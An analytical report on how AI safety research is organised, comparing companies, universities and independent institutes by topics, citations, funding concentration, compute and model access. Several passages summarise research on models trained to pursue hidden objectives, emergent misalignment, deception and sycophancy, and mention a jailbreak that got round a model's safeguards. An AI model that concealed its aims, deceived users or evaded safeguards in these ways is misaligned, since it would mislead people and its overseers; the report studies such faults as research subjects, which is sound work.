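The forecast now looks too pessimistic about model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and had four teams try to discover it, three of which succeeded. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, since Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach and might continue it against the company's incentives. OpenAI's work is harder to reconcile with their forecast. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models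 to give bad advice in one area, found that the models then misbehaved in others, and traced this to patterns inside the models. They were following up a discovery by researchers at Truthful AI, a small nonprofit, so an outside group influenced what the company studied.

The incentives may have changed. Once companies suspect that ordinary training can produce similar faults, a deliberately faulty model becomes useful for fixing the product. But this explanation comes after the fact, and it is not very strong because incentives can be used to explain both neglect and interest.

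The forecast for multi-agent safety was more accurate, at least at first. Strauss and colleagues found that research on the safety of AI agents, alone or in groups, was notably absent from company work up to March 2025. Later that year, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Distributional AGI Safety*. *Distributional AGI Safety* argues that very general abilities could arise from many interacting agents, and proposes that these agents operate in markets with built-in safeguards. It is a proposal rather than an experiment, but it directly addresses multi-agent safety.

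Safety by design would partly mean replacing deep learning, the technique behind all the leading models, and companies have little reason to abandon what they sell. Other organisations have taken up only some of this work. The British government's research agency, ARIA, put £59 million into one version of safety by design, which seeks mathematical guarantees. But MIRI, an independent institute that sells no models, moved away from the mathematical theory of agents because it doubted that the work would produce results in time.

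A few papers show that a topic now gets some work, but not how much. The 2026 conference survey described earlier cannot show this either, because it misses much company work that appears only as preprints or on company websites. Finding out would require a new count of company papers using the 2024 categories.

### Companies employ fewer researchers than their influence suggests

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated that only about 15% of technical safety staff (90 of 604 full-time equivalents) work at the four large companies. He counted only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, and he conceded that other company staff may do some safety work. If the true company figure were twice as high and the other figures were correct, the companies' share would be about 26% (180 of 694), a substantial minority but hardly "much of the field". In *Anthropic,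 OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in safety staff looked like a "rounding error" beside spending on making systems more powerful.

The companies get attention out of proportion to their numbers. In Strauss and colleagues' data, the companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Google DeepMind alone had 69,453 citations, more than the four most cited universities together. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Averages like these depend on a few famous papers, but company researchers were also more likely to write one. After allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that working at a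 company multiplied the odds of being among the most cited 1% by about 4.5.

Companies may get more citations partly because they hire academics who were already successful. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) considered this explanation but did not determine how large the effect is. It cited an earlier study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), which found that scientists' citations at first rose after they moved to a company. Hiring already successful people cannot explain that rise, so companies apparently offer some advantage of their own, perhaps data, computing power or publicity.

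Most safety researchers work outside companies, but companies can still influence them by publishing widely read papers, supervising fellows and offering jobs. Companies also fund research elsewhere, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) says that commercial motives often favour profitable topics. It is less clear whether this influence changes what outsiders study. A university researcher may cite an Anthropic paper because it started a new line of work, or only because it describes a model she used.

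### Who counts as a company researcher?

All these comparisons depend on being able to tell company researchers from university researchers. Kasirzadeh, whose 2026 paper on AI ethics and AI safety is discussed below, lists both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind as affiliations. Strauss and colleagues track both institutions but give each author only one affiliation per paper, so they would have to count her as wholly academic or wholly corporate.

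People like her may matter a lot to the field. *What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 study by social science PhD students, mapped who had written papers with whom, using 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 with 1,815 authors. Each pair of co-authors on a paper got a link of strength 1/√(n−1), where n is the number of authors, so the link was 1 for a two-author paper and 0.1 for each pair on a paper with 101 authors. The students calculated betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others.

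Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, yet this group made up over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Both figures can be true only if much less than a quarter of the authors were above that percentile, since 60% of a quarter would be 15% of all authors. This can happen if most authors tie at zero. An author with only one paper in the collection does score zero, because all their co-authors are already directly linked to each other. Such an author has also had less chance to show a second affiliation, so the result is partly due to some people having written several papers.

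Most authors with several affiliations had changed jobs mid-career, often moving between universities and companies. If a researcher chose her topic at a university but published the results after joining a company, a paper count could wrongly attribute the choice of topic to the company.

Among institutions, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers, but elite universities had better connections to other well-connected institutions. The students concluded that companies are surprisingly insular. Strauss and colleagues also found little co-authorship between companies and universities. But the students' collection was small, and they had picked it by hand from landmark papers, social media and expert reading lists. One reader pointed out that the MATS fellowship alone had contributed to about 185 papers. The students also worried that fellows who list their university as their affiliation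 could make universities look more central than they are.

### Selection and influence

Even with perfect records of who worked where, a difference between company and university papers could have two explanations. Researchers may join employers who already share their interests (selection), or an employer may change what they study (influence). If Anthropic stopped funding interpretability, many of its researchers would probably try to continue the work elsewhere if selection explained its many papers on the subject, but many would probably change topics if influence did.

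Researchers can sometimes choose an employer that lets them keep working on the same topic. OpenAI's Superalignment team had used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons do in an older model, GPT-2, as a step towards having AI help with safety research. After OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led it, announced that he would continue working on AI-assisted safety research at Anthropic. But Leike was senior and well known, and a junior researcher might have had to take whatever project was available.

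*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* offers a method for separating the two on a larger scale, although it applied it to citations rather than topics. It first modelled which deep learning researchers were likely to move from a university to a company. It then matched each person who moved with a similar one who stayed, and compared how the citations of the two groups changed. With topics in place of citations, the estimate would be

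influence = (change in topic share among movers) − (change among matched stayers)

Suppose both groups devote 20% of their papers to human feedback before the move. Afterwards, the movers devote 50% and the stayers 30%. The stayers' share rose by 10 percentage points because the subject became more fashionable everywhere, so we subtract those 10 points from the movers' 30-point rise and estimate the influence at 20 points.

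Using this method for safety research would require matching people by their earlier topics as well as by their success. Even then, if researchers moved because they had just developed a new interest and began publishing on it afterwards, the calculation would wrongly count the change as the employer's influence. Drafts and grant applications from before the move could reveal some of these cases. Studying what happens when a company changes its priorities would also help, because the researchers already there did not join for the new ones. The most direct evidence would be a list of the projects that staff proposed and managers refused, but only the companies have that. For now, nobody can say how much of the difference in topics is due to the employer's influence.

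### Research communities also shape topics

Researchers with the same kind of employer can study very different things, because they belong to communities with their own conferences, heroes and ideas of what is important. AI ethics and AI safety are the clearest example. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Only the ethics papers used terms to do with racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision, and only the safety papers used terms for catastrophic risks and for backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. Both groups studied how to learn human values, explain models' decisions and make benchmarks trustworthy.

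The communities also disagree about priorities, and Roytburg and Miller describe two of the main arguments. Some critics of AI safety say that its concern with unlikely but enormous disasters takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some critics of AI ethics reply that engineers cannot do much with a demand for "justice" unless someone turns it into a technical requirement. A researcher who accepts one of these arguments has a reason to choose some topics and avoid others, regardless of her employer.

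Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how seriously each ethics or safety paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged", meaning low on both scales. The other field never came up in 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. "Disengaged" is harsh for some of these, since a paper on detecting backdoors may have no reason to discuss ethics. The scores are also less certain than such a precise percentage suggests. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement became substantial after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so their judgments were no longer independent of the model's.

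Roytburg and Miller's figures also show a real divide that is easy to exaggerate. They found that 5% of papers provided over 85% of the connections between ethics and safety. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one community rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. But 51% of authors with at least two papers in their data had used keywords from both fields. Many people evidently write about both subjects, though mostly with colleagues from one side.

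Neither study separates the influence of a researcher's community from that of their employer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from conferences but gathered some of their safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so part of the difference in topics could come from where the researchers work. They did not examine funding or the sociology of the two communities, and they acknowledge that such factors may be the main cause of the most hostile exchanges.

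Both explanations can also apply at once. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to the influence of people concerned with existential risk. If a company hires mostly from the AI safety community, research on bias can disappear from its publications without a manager telling anyone to stop working on it.

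## How dependence on a few funders affects research

Universities and independent institutes do not sell AI models, so they need outside money to pay their researchers. In AI safety, that money often comes from one of a few wealthy donors. Three numbers show how much a research group depends on its funders: the largest funder's share of its budget, the length of its grants, and the cost of losing the largest grant.

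Suppose an institute spends $500,000 a month, gets 70% of this from one foundation, and has $2.1 million in savings. If the foundation withdraws, the institute is short by $350,000 a month and its savings last six months. If the foundation had provided only 35%, the savings would last a year, giving the institute much more time to find a new donor before its staff start looking for other jobs.

### Who pays for safety research outside companies

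Spending on AI safety used to be very low. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that two institutes, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, did almost all the work in 2014 and together spent $1.75 million. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had safety programmes, and total spending was about $6.6 million.

Much of the later growth came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It started a programme on AI risk in 2016 and quickly became the main grantmaker. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put its grants in this area at $330 million by 2023. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reports committing $168 million to technical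 safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, lists eleven funders. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
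|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 5% | 50 | 3% |

Many of these figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to each other. The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 is higher than Coefficient's own figure, perhaps because Coefficient leaves out policy work. The fall in Coefficient's share in 2026 depends mostly on the estimates for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The bulletin doubled Longview's total for the first half of the year to estimate its full-year giving, and based its estimate for the OpenAI Foundation partly on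 $130 million in grants so far. If neither gave any more this year, Coefficient's share would be 67%.

The eleven funders also draw on fewer than eleven fortunes. The investor Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both he and Moskovitz are helping to start Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders. However, the table leaves out companies, governments and ordinary university budgets. A professor who studies robustness on a university salary may not depend on any of these donors.

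Individual groups can depend on one funder much more than the field as a whole does. Resolution, a new alignment institute led by Geoffrey Irving, is starting with Coefficient as its only funder. The grant is for up to $160 million, but $52 million of that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

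Even large grants are often short. Coefficient Giving is granting Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, $68 million over three. Smaller projects can expect even less time. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offers one to two years of funding. A doctorate usually takes longer than any of these grants. A researcher with a two-year grant has to apply for the next one after little more than a year, so it is risky to choose a question that will take three years to answer.

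### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its Future Fund in February 2022, and by August the fund had given roughly $32 million to AI safety. Only Open Philanthropy gave more that year, about $73 million. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, and the Future Fund closed.

The fund's grantees lost future income, and many who had received money after 11 August also had to return it, even if they had already budgeted for it or spent it. Others did not know whether they would have to repay anything, and AI Safety Camp lost a member of staff because of this uncertainty. University researchers were probably harmed less. In an interview for Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the social scientist Shazeda Ahmed said that the fund had paid for some computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research. Professors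 who lose such a grant go back to teaching, while a camp organiser may be left without a salary.

The field as a whole survived, and by McAleese's estimate the number of technical safety staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. But this was a fairly mild test, because the largest funder, Coefficient, was still giving. Based on 2025 figures, if Coefficient stopped, the other funders would have to more than double their grants to replace even half of what it gave.

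### How funders influence research without giving orders

A foundation can change what researchers study simply by choosing whom to support. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research rather than through applications, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. It also helps to create organisations it thinks should exist. According to Coefficient, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Two people's opinions can therefore be enough to start a line of research.

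Grantmakers' opinions matter more in AI safety than in many other fields. Campos and Schiff point out that environmental donors can measure water quality or carbon emissions, while nobody can observe a catastrophe that a safety grant prevented. Grantmakers therefore have to rely on their own views about how AI will develop and which research will help. In the mid-2010s, influence in the field shifted from MIRI, which thought alignment extremely hard and expected sudden progress in AI, to people who were less pessimistic and expected more gradual progress. One of them was Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Campos and Schiff argue that Open Philanthropy's money gave it many ways to express its "strategic preferences and ideology". Research also became more experimental in these years, though better AI models would probably have caused this anyway.

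Applicants who believe that Coefficient likes one approach also have a reason to propose it, even if they think another is better. They may also avoid criticising the funder or those close to it. Some researchers who wrote a critical paper about the study of existential risk have said that colleagues argued with them over whether it would lose them grants.

Grant renewal gives the funder another chance to influence the work. An institute whose grant ends next year will probably listen when the person who decides on the next one suggests a new project. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to plan bigger projects, buy more computing power and pay higher salaries. Most directors would welcome this, but it could favour research that can use a lot of money over research that mostly needs time.

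Funders sometimes give money partly to have a say in what the recipient does. Open Philanthropy once granted $30 million to OpenAI. Critics said the grant had helped OpenAI speed up AI development. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant might have led it to pay more attention to safety. Campos and Schiff use the dispute to show how hard it is to judge a grant when people disagree about what would have happened without it.

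A funder with strong views can also help neglected questions get studied. Redwood helped to pioneer AI control, which hardly appears in the counts of conference and company papers described earlier. There would probably be even less work on it without donors who thought it important. But if Coefficient is wrong about which questions matter, few other funders are large enough to correct the mistake.

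### Technology companies' money in universities

Universities have more sources of income than most institutes, but some of that income comes from the companies whose products their researchers study. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla looked up all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and the University of Toronto. They used personal websites and CVs to record whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of fourteen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

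The Abdallas could determine the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received such money. Among the 33 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, 19 (58%) had received it. When the Abdallas also counted student funding and past work for the companies, including internships, the shares rose to 84% for all professors and 97% for those who wrote on ethics. They also found that 10 of 17 opinion and review pieces on the social effects of AI in the journals *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with financial ties to the companies.

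These figures show that ties to technology companies are common, but probably overstate how common. A single award on a website was enough for a "yes", while a "no" required a reasonably complete CV, so professors who published little about themselves were more likely to be classed as "unknown". If all 16 unknown cases among the ethics researchers had received no company money, the share would fall from 58% to 39%. The ethics researchers were no more likely to have received company money than AI researchers in general, of whom 48 of 83 (58%) had, so the companies may simply have been funding people who worked on AI. The 97% is weaker evidence of influence, because one internship many years ago is enough to count. Mohamed Abdalla, who discloses a past internship at Google, would meet this criterion.

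The study did not test whether the money changed anyone's research. The Abdallas argued that it could, using the tobacco industry as an example. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer grew, cigarette companies published a statement in over 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with health researchers. By 1986, the research council they set up claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Some of this research was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine was addictive. The companies also looked for scientists who would support them in public.

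The Abdallas saw patterns similar to the tobacco industry's in technology companies' grants, conference sponsorship and ties to prominent academics, but acknowledged problems with the comparison. Technology has probably done more good than harm, and it is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm damaged democracy than that a smoker died of lung cancer. Researchers also often need a company's cooperation to study its systems. Most importantly, internal documents released in lawsuits revealed the cigarette companies' intentions, and no similar collection exists for AI, so the Abdallas did not claim that technology companies were trying to distort research. They argued that funding can bias researchers even if nobody intends it.

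Some early readers thought that peer review would prevent funders from distorting research. The Abdallas answered that peer review in medical journals had not protected research on smoking. This is a good answer because reviewers can find errors in a paper but cannot review a study that nobody proposed. The Abdallas were less convincing when they said they chose tobacco partly to provoke a negative gut reaction in readers who did not take conflicts of interest seriously. That may get people's attention, but it makes it easier to forget that the tobacco case rests on evidence of refused projects, which the AI case lacks.

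Some evidence suggests that company funding has not pushed academics out of the subject. Strauss and colleagues found that research on ethics and bias had dwindled at companies but continued at universities. But they did not record who funded the papers, so company funding could still have made university research milder or more technical.

### Philanthropy and the AI safety community

Donors can also help build the community that later applies to them for funding. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities hold together a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to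 use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and from the study of existential risk.

The activities support each other. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a student who joins a reading group, follows debates on a forum, decides to work on AI risk, and takes a job at a technology company, where she keeps reading the community's research. A grant can help at almost any point, by paying for a course, an adviser or a researcher. With a prize, by contrast, the donor sets a question, many people try to answer it, and only the winners get paid, so a small sum can direct a lot of unpaid work. The Future Fund, for example, put $30,000 into prizes for robustness research at a computer vision conference.

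Ahmed told Hendrix that FTX's money prompted the study because she wanted to see what would happen when a small, close-knit group suddenly had far more to spend. In 2024, after FTX had collapsed, she found the group larger than ever. She also said some professors who took money from FTX's fund thought of it as an ordinary grant and did not ask about the ideas behind it. This could mean that the money drew them into a project they did not understand, or that they took it and went on thinking as before. Finding out which would require comparing their research before and after the grant.

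Readers on LessWrong said little about the argument. One found the introduction hard to read and complained that it described many activities without making its main point clear. Campos and Schiff give a more substantial answer. Campos belongs to the community himself, as the founder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. When the field began, it had no degree programmes or established ways to recognise good researchers. Donors therefore paid for courses, forums and new organisations, and supported people with unusual backgrounds.

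The AI safety community had reasons to build its own institutions, but those reasons do not make its research reliable. Campos and Schiff accept that much of the work appeared without formal peer review, and they cite critics who call the field a "near-monoculture". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who avoided academia's problems may also have lost some of its strengths.

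### Remedies and their limits

The Abdallas wanted every researcher to publish a full list of funders and past employers, but they thought disclosure was not enough. They suggested that companies could give money to national funding bodies instead of individual researchers, and that AI ethics could move out of computer science departments. They believed that researchers who study the effects of a company's technology should be financially independent of that company. This would be expensive for universities and would not reduce dependence on philanthropists.

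Having several funders helps a group survive the loss of one. FAR.AI, an independent institute, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). But funders who share the same views may all turn down the same project. The next large donors may also have conflicts of interest. Resolution expects a lot of new money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. That would shift some of the field's dependence from Coefficient to people whose wealth rises when AI companies do well.

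Regranting lets more people decide how a donor's money is spent, although the money still comes from that donor. The donor gives several people, called regrantors, a budget each, and they decide independently whom to support. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a programme in which 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund argues that regrantors notice projects that full-time grantmakers miss, because each has different contacts and expertise. In 2023, for example, a regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness by Rob Long, who later founded Eleos AI, an institute on the subject.

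Manifund's main success story is less persuasive. Four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund estimates that if this money had been an investment in a start-up, the stake would now be worth $7.6 million. But it bases that value on the $160 million Resolution received from Coefficient. Regrantors do well by this measure if they can predict what the largest funder will like, so their success is weak evidence of independence. Manifund also says that many of its best regrantors have worked for AI companies.

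Governments can fund research on questions that donors dislike, but they often share the cost with the same funders. When the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project, a grant programme led by the UK's AI Security Institute, began in 2025 with £15 million, and its partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. It offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. An academic whom Coefficient has turned down can apply there instead, but £15 million was only about 6% of what Coefficient committed that year. Ministers can also change their priorities, and a government that hopes to attract AI companies may be reluctant to fund research that would embarrass them.

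## What makes research fast or slow in each kind of organisation

A useful measure of research pace is the time from asking a question to having a result that others can rely on. This includes the months a professor spends applying for a grant before anyone runs an experiment. It can also include hiring people, getting access to models and computing power, doing the work, clearing the result for release, and having other researchers review it.

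Some projects avoid most of these delays. A volunteer who studies a small open model needs no grant, no new staff and no permission to publish. But if the project takes 400 hours, she will need 80 weeks at five hours a week, while a full-time researcher could finish in ten weeks.

### A university project and a company project

Suppose a professor and a company researcher both want to know whether a new training method makes a model more honest, and both already have the models and chips they need. The months below are invented for illustration, because nobody seems to have published measurements of how long each stage takes in safety research.

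| Stage | University (months) | Company (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or internal approval | 9 | 1 |
| Hiring | 4 | 0 |
| Experiments | 4 | 2 |
| Clearance | 0 | 2 |
| Outside review | 5 | none |
| Total | 22 | 5 |

The company publishes after 5 months, or 11 if it imposes a six-month embargo (a fixed wait before publication). Nobody outside the company has reviewed the result in either case. The professor could release an unreviewed preprint after 17 months, so the company's lead in releasing unreviewed work is 12 months, or 6 with the embargo.

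Faster experiments help most when experiments take up a large share of a project's total time. If experiments became instant, the university's project would take 18 months instead of 22, making it about 1.2 times as fast. The company's project would take 3 months instead of 5, making it about 1.7 times as fast. With the embargo, the company's project would take 9 months instead of 11, so it would also be about 1.2 times as fast.

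In practice, the stages overlap. A professor may start with an existing student while waiting for the grant, and a company researcher may have to wait for chips that a product team is using.

### Money and people

Grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) have become harder to get. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) report that the NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but the number of new grants fell by about 20% and the share of successful applications dropped from 26% to 19%. If every application had the same chance, a researcher would need an average of 3.8 attempts to get a grant at the old rate and 5.3 at the new one, though real chances differ a lot between applicants. Each failed attempt takes up time in writing the application and waiting for an answer.

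In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for research on AI in science, with the first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer think that calls with such short deadlines may favour universities that already have teams, partners and administrators in place. An independent institute may get money faster, since a typical Coefficient grant needs only two people's approval, but we can't infer from this how many weeks approval takes.

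Companies have long been able to outbid universities for staff. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 76 of 154 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada (49%) took their first jobs in industry in 2010. The share peaked at 77% in 2022, then fell to 65% in 2024, or 63% if the total includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Industry hired 288 in 2024, about as many as the 280 it hired in 2022, while the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145. Universities are apparently finding it easier to recruit new AI researchers than they did a few years ago.

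University groups may lose the people who lead their projects. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. Their research tended to become less novel and have less impact after they moved, so a company that hires quickly does not necessarily get better research. A university can also stop a group from hiring, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute.

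### Computing power

Researchers who have few chips must wait longer for experiments or choose smaller ones. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, called unequal access to computing power the "compute divide". They used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to study how publishing changed after 2012, when a system trained on graphics processing units (GPUs) won a well-known image recognition contest and deep learning took off. They used conferences outside AI, where deep learning had changed little, to estimate how many papers each kind of organisation would have published without the rise of deep learning.

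Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than this estimate, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. The comparison is good evidence that deep learning helped the firms and elite universities, but weaker evidence that chips were the reason, because the firms also had more data and could pay more for staff. Ahmed and Wahed linked the gap to computing power partly by analysing the words in the papers. In a later paper with Neil Thompson, they found that companies were also taking the lead in basic AI research, and Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting priced out.

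By 2025, universities had almost stopped producing leading models on their own. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models that year. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and most of the rest were collaborations between the two. Epoch AI selected the models, so the list isn't exhaustive. Few safety projects need to train a leading model from scratch, but developers released 80 of the 95 without the training code. An outsider who wants to test a change to the training must spend time writing a substitute first, which the company's own staff don't have to do.

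In a 2024 survey cited by Allen and Taufer, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing in the cloud. An experiment that needs 2,000 GPU-hours takes three weeks on four GPUs and about 31 hours on 64, if the work divides evenly among them. A student with four GPUs can still run the experiment, but running it ten times would take her about seven months.

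Public programmes reduce the shortage somewhat. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run its permanent successor. An older national programme approves small requests quickly. But about 71% of the users of such national resources from 2014 to 2023 were researchers at the most research-intensive universities, and they used roughly three quarters of the computing time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) predicted that public efforts would improve access but would be unlikely to narrow the divide much.

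Two studies suggest that the shortage matters less than one would expect from these numbers. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers using more computing power tended to get more citations, but found no strong link between computing power and whether the researchers worked in academia or industry. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by examining papers from leading conferences on language processing. But both studies covered only published papers, so they leave out projects abandoned for lack of chips, and citations do not measure how long the work took.

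### Access to models

Outside researchers also depend on companies for the models they study. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, researchers can only send prompts and read the answers, which would not be enough for the professor's experiment. Grey-box access also gives them some information about the model's internal states and lets them train it further on their own data. White-box access includes everything, down to the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders often have only black-box access and that developers decide who gets more. Some government testers and independent institutes have had deeper access.

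Permission from the company may not be enough either. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to models or computing. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements for the applicants' universities and found only three. But six programmes did not state how long access would last, and in eight or nine it was unclear whether a successful applicant could start the intended work without further action by their university. That last figure is very uncertain, because it includes programmes that may cause no trouble in practice and because the two AI-assisted rounds of coding agreed only weakly on which programmes were unclear.

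Lavinda also described a delay she had experienced. She had been awarded a 25-person workspace for her research team, but the university's policy required a review even of free AI tools. She requested a review and received an automatic ticket. Eighteen days later, nobody had given her a decision or told her what else to send. One case cannot show how long universities usually take, but it is easy to leave a delay like this out of a project schedule.

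Access to a model can also end suddenly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government restricted it because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed with the decision but removed access for all users. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, users regained access on 1 July. An outside project that needed Fable 5 would have had to pause for 19 days.

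A model's safeguards may hinder research even when researchers still have access to the model. *Model access for third-parties*, a post on LessWrong, argued that outside safety researchers should get the same access as company staff, but its author had not seen any outside researchers complain that models refused to help with their work. A reader replied that safeguards against hacking had recently been "a huge issue" for research on AI control. Company staff may be able to use versions without some of these safeguards, while outsiders usually have to ask for them.

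Getting access to a restricted model can take months. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted model Mythos Preview, and that the company had given no date for a formal application programme. Government bodies have no guarantee of access either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a September 2026 case involving the UK's AI Security Institute.

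### What automated researchers can do

AI agents can now do some of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five others, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After another AI system checked the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score, and tried again. The agents could read each other's results.

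The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum score of 1 would get 0.5, because it made half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined these shares by taking their geometric mean, so a method that improved two benchmarks and did nothing for a third got zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

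For all ten faults, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, and 8.6 hours on the four faults where a human idea had scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities.

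The comparison was unfair to the humans, who could not see a score and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost. Each used about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the GPUs. One researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

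A well-equipped university could do much of this research. At half an hour each, the study's 1,601 recorded methods come to about 800 GPU-hours of training, or a little over eight days on four such GPUs. But one part required a model that outsiders cannot access. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, and asked it to fix all ten faults together. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%, close to the released version's 72%.

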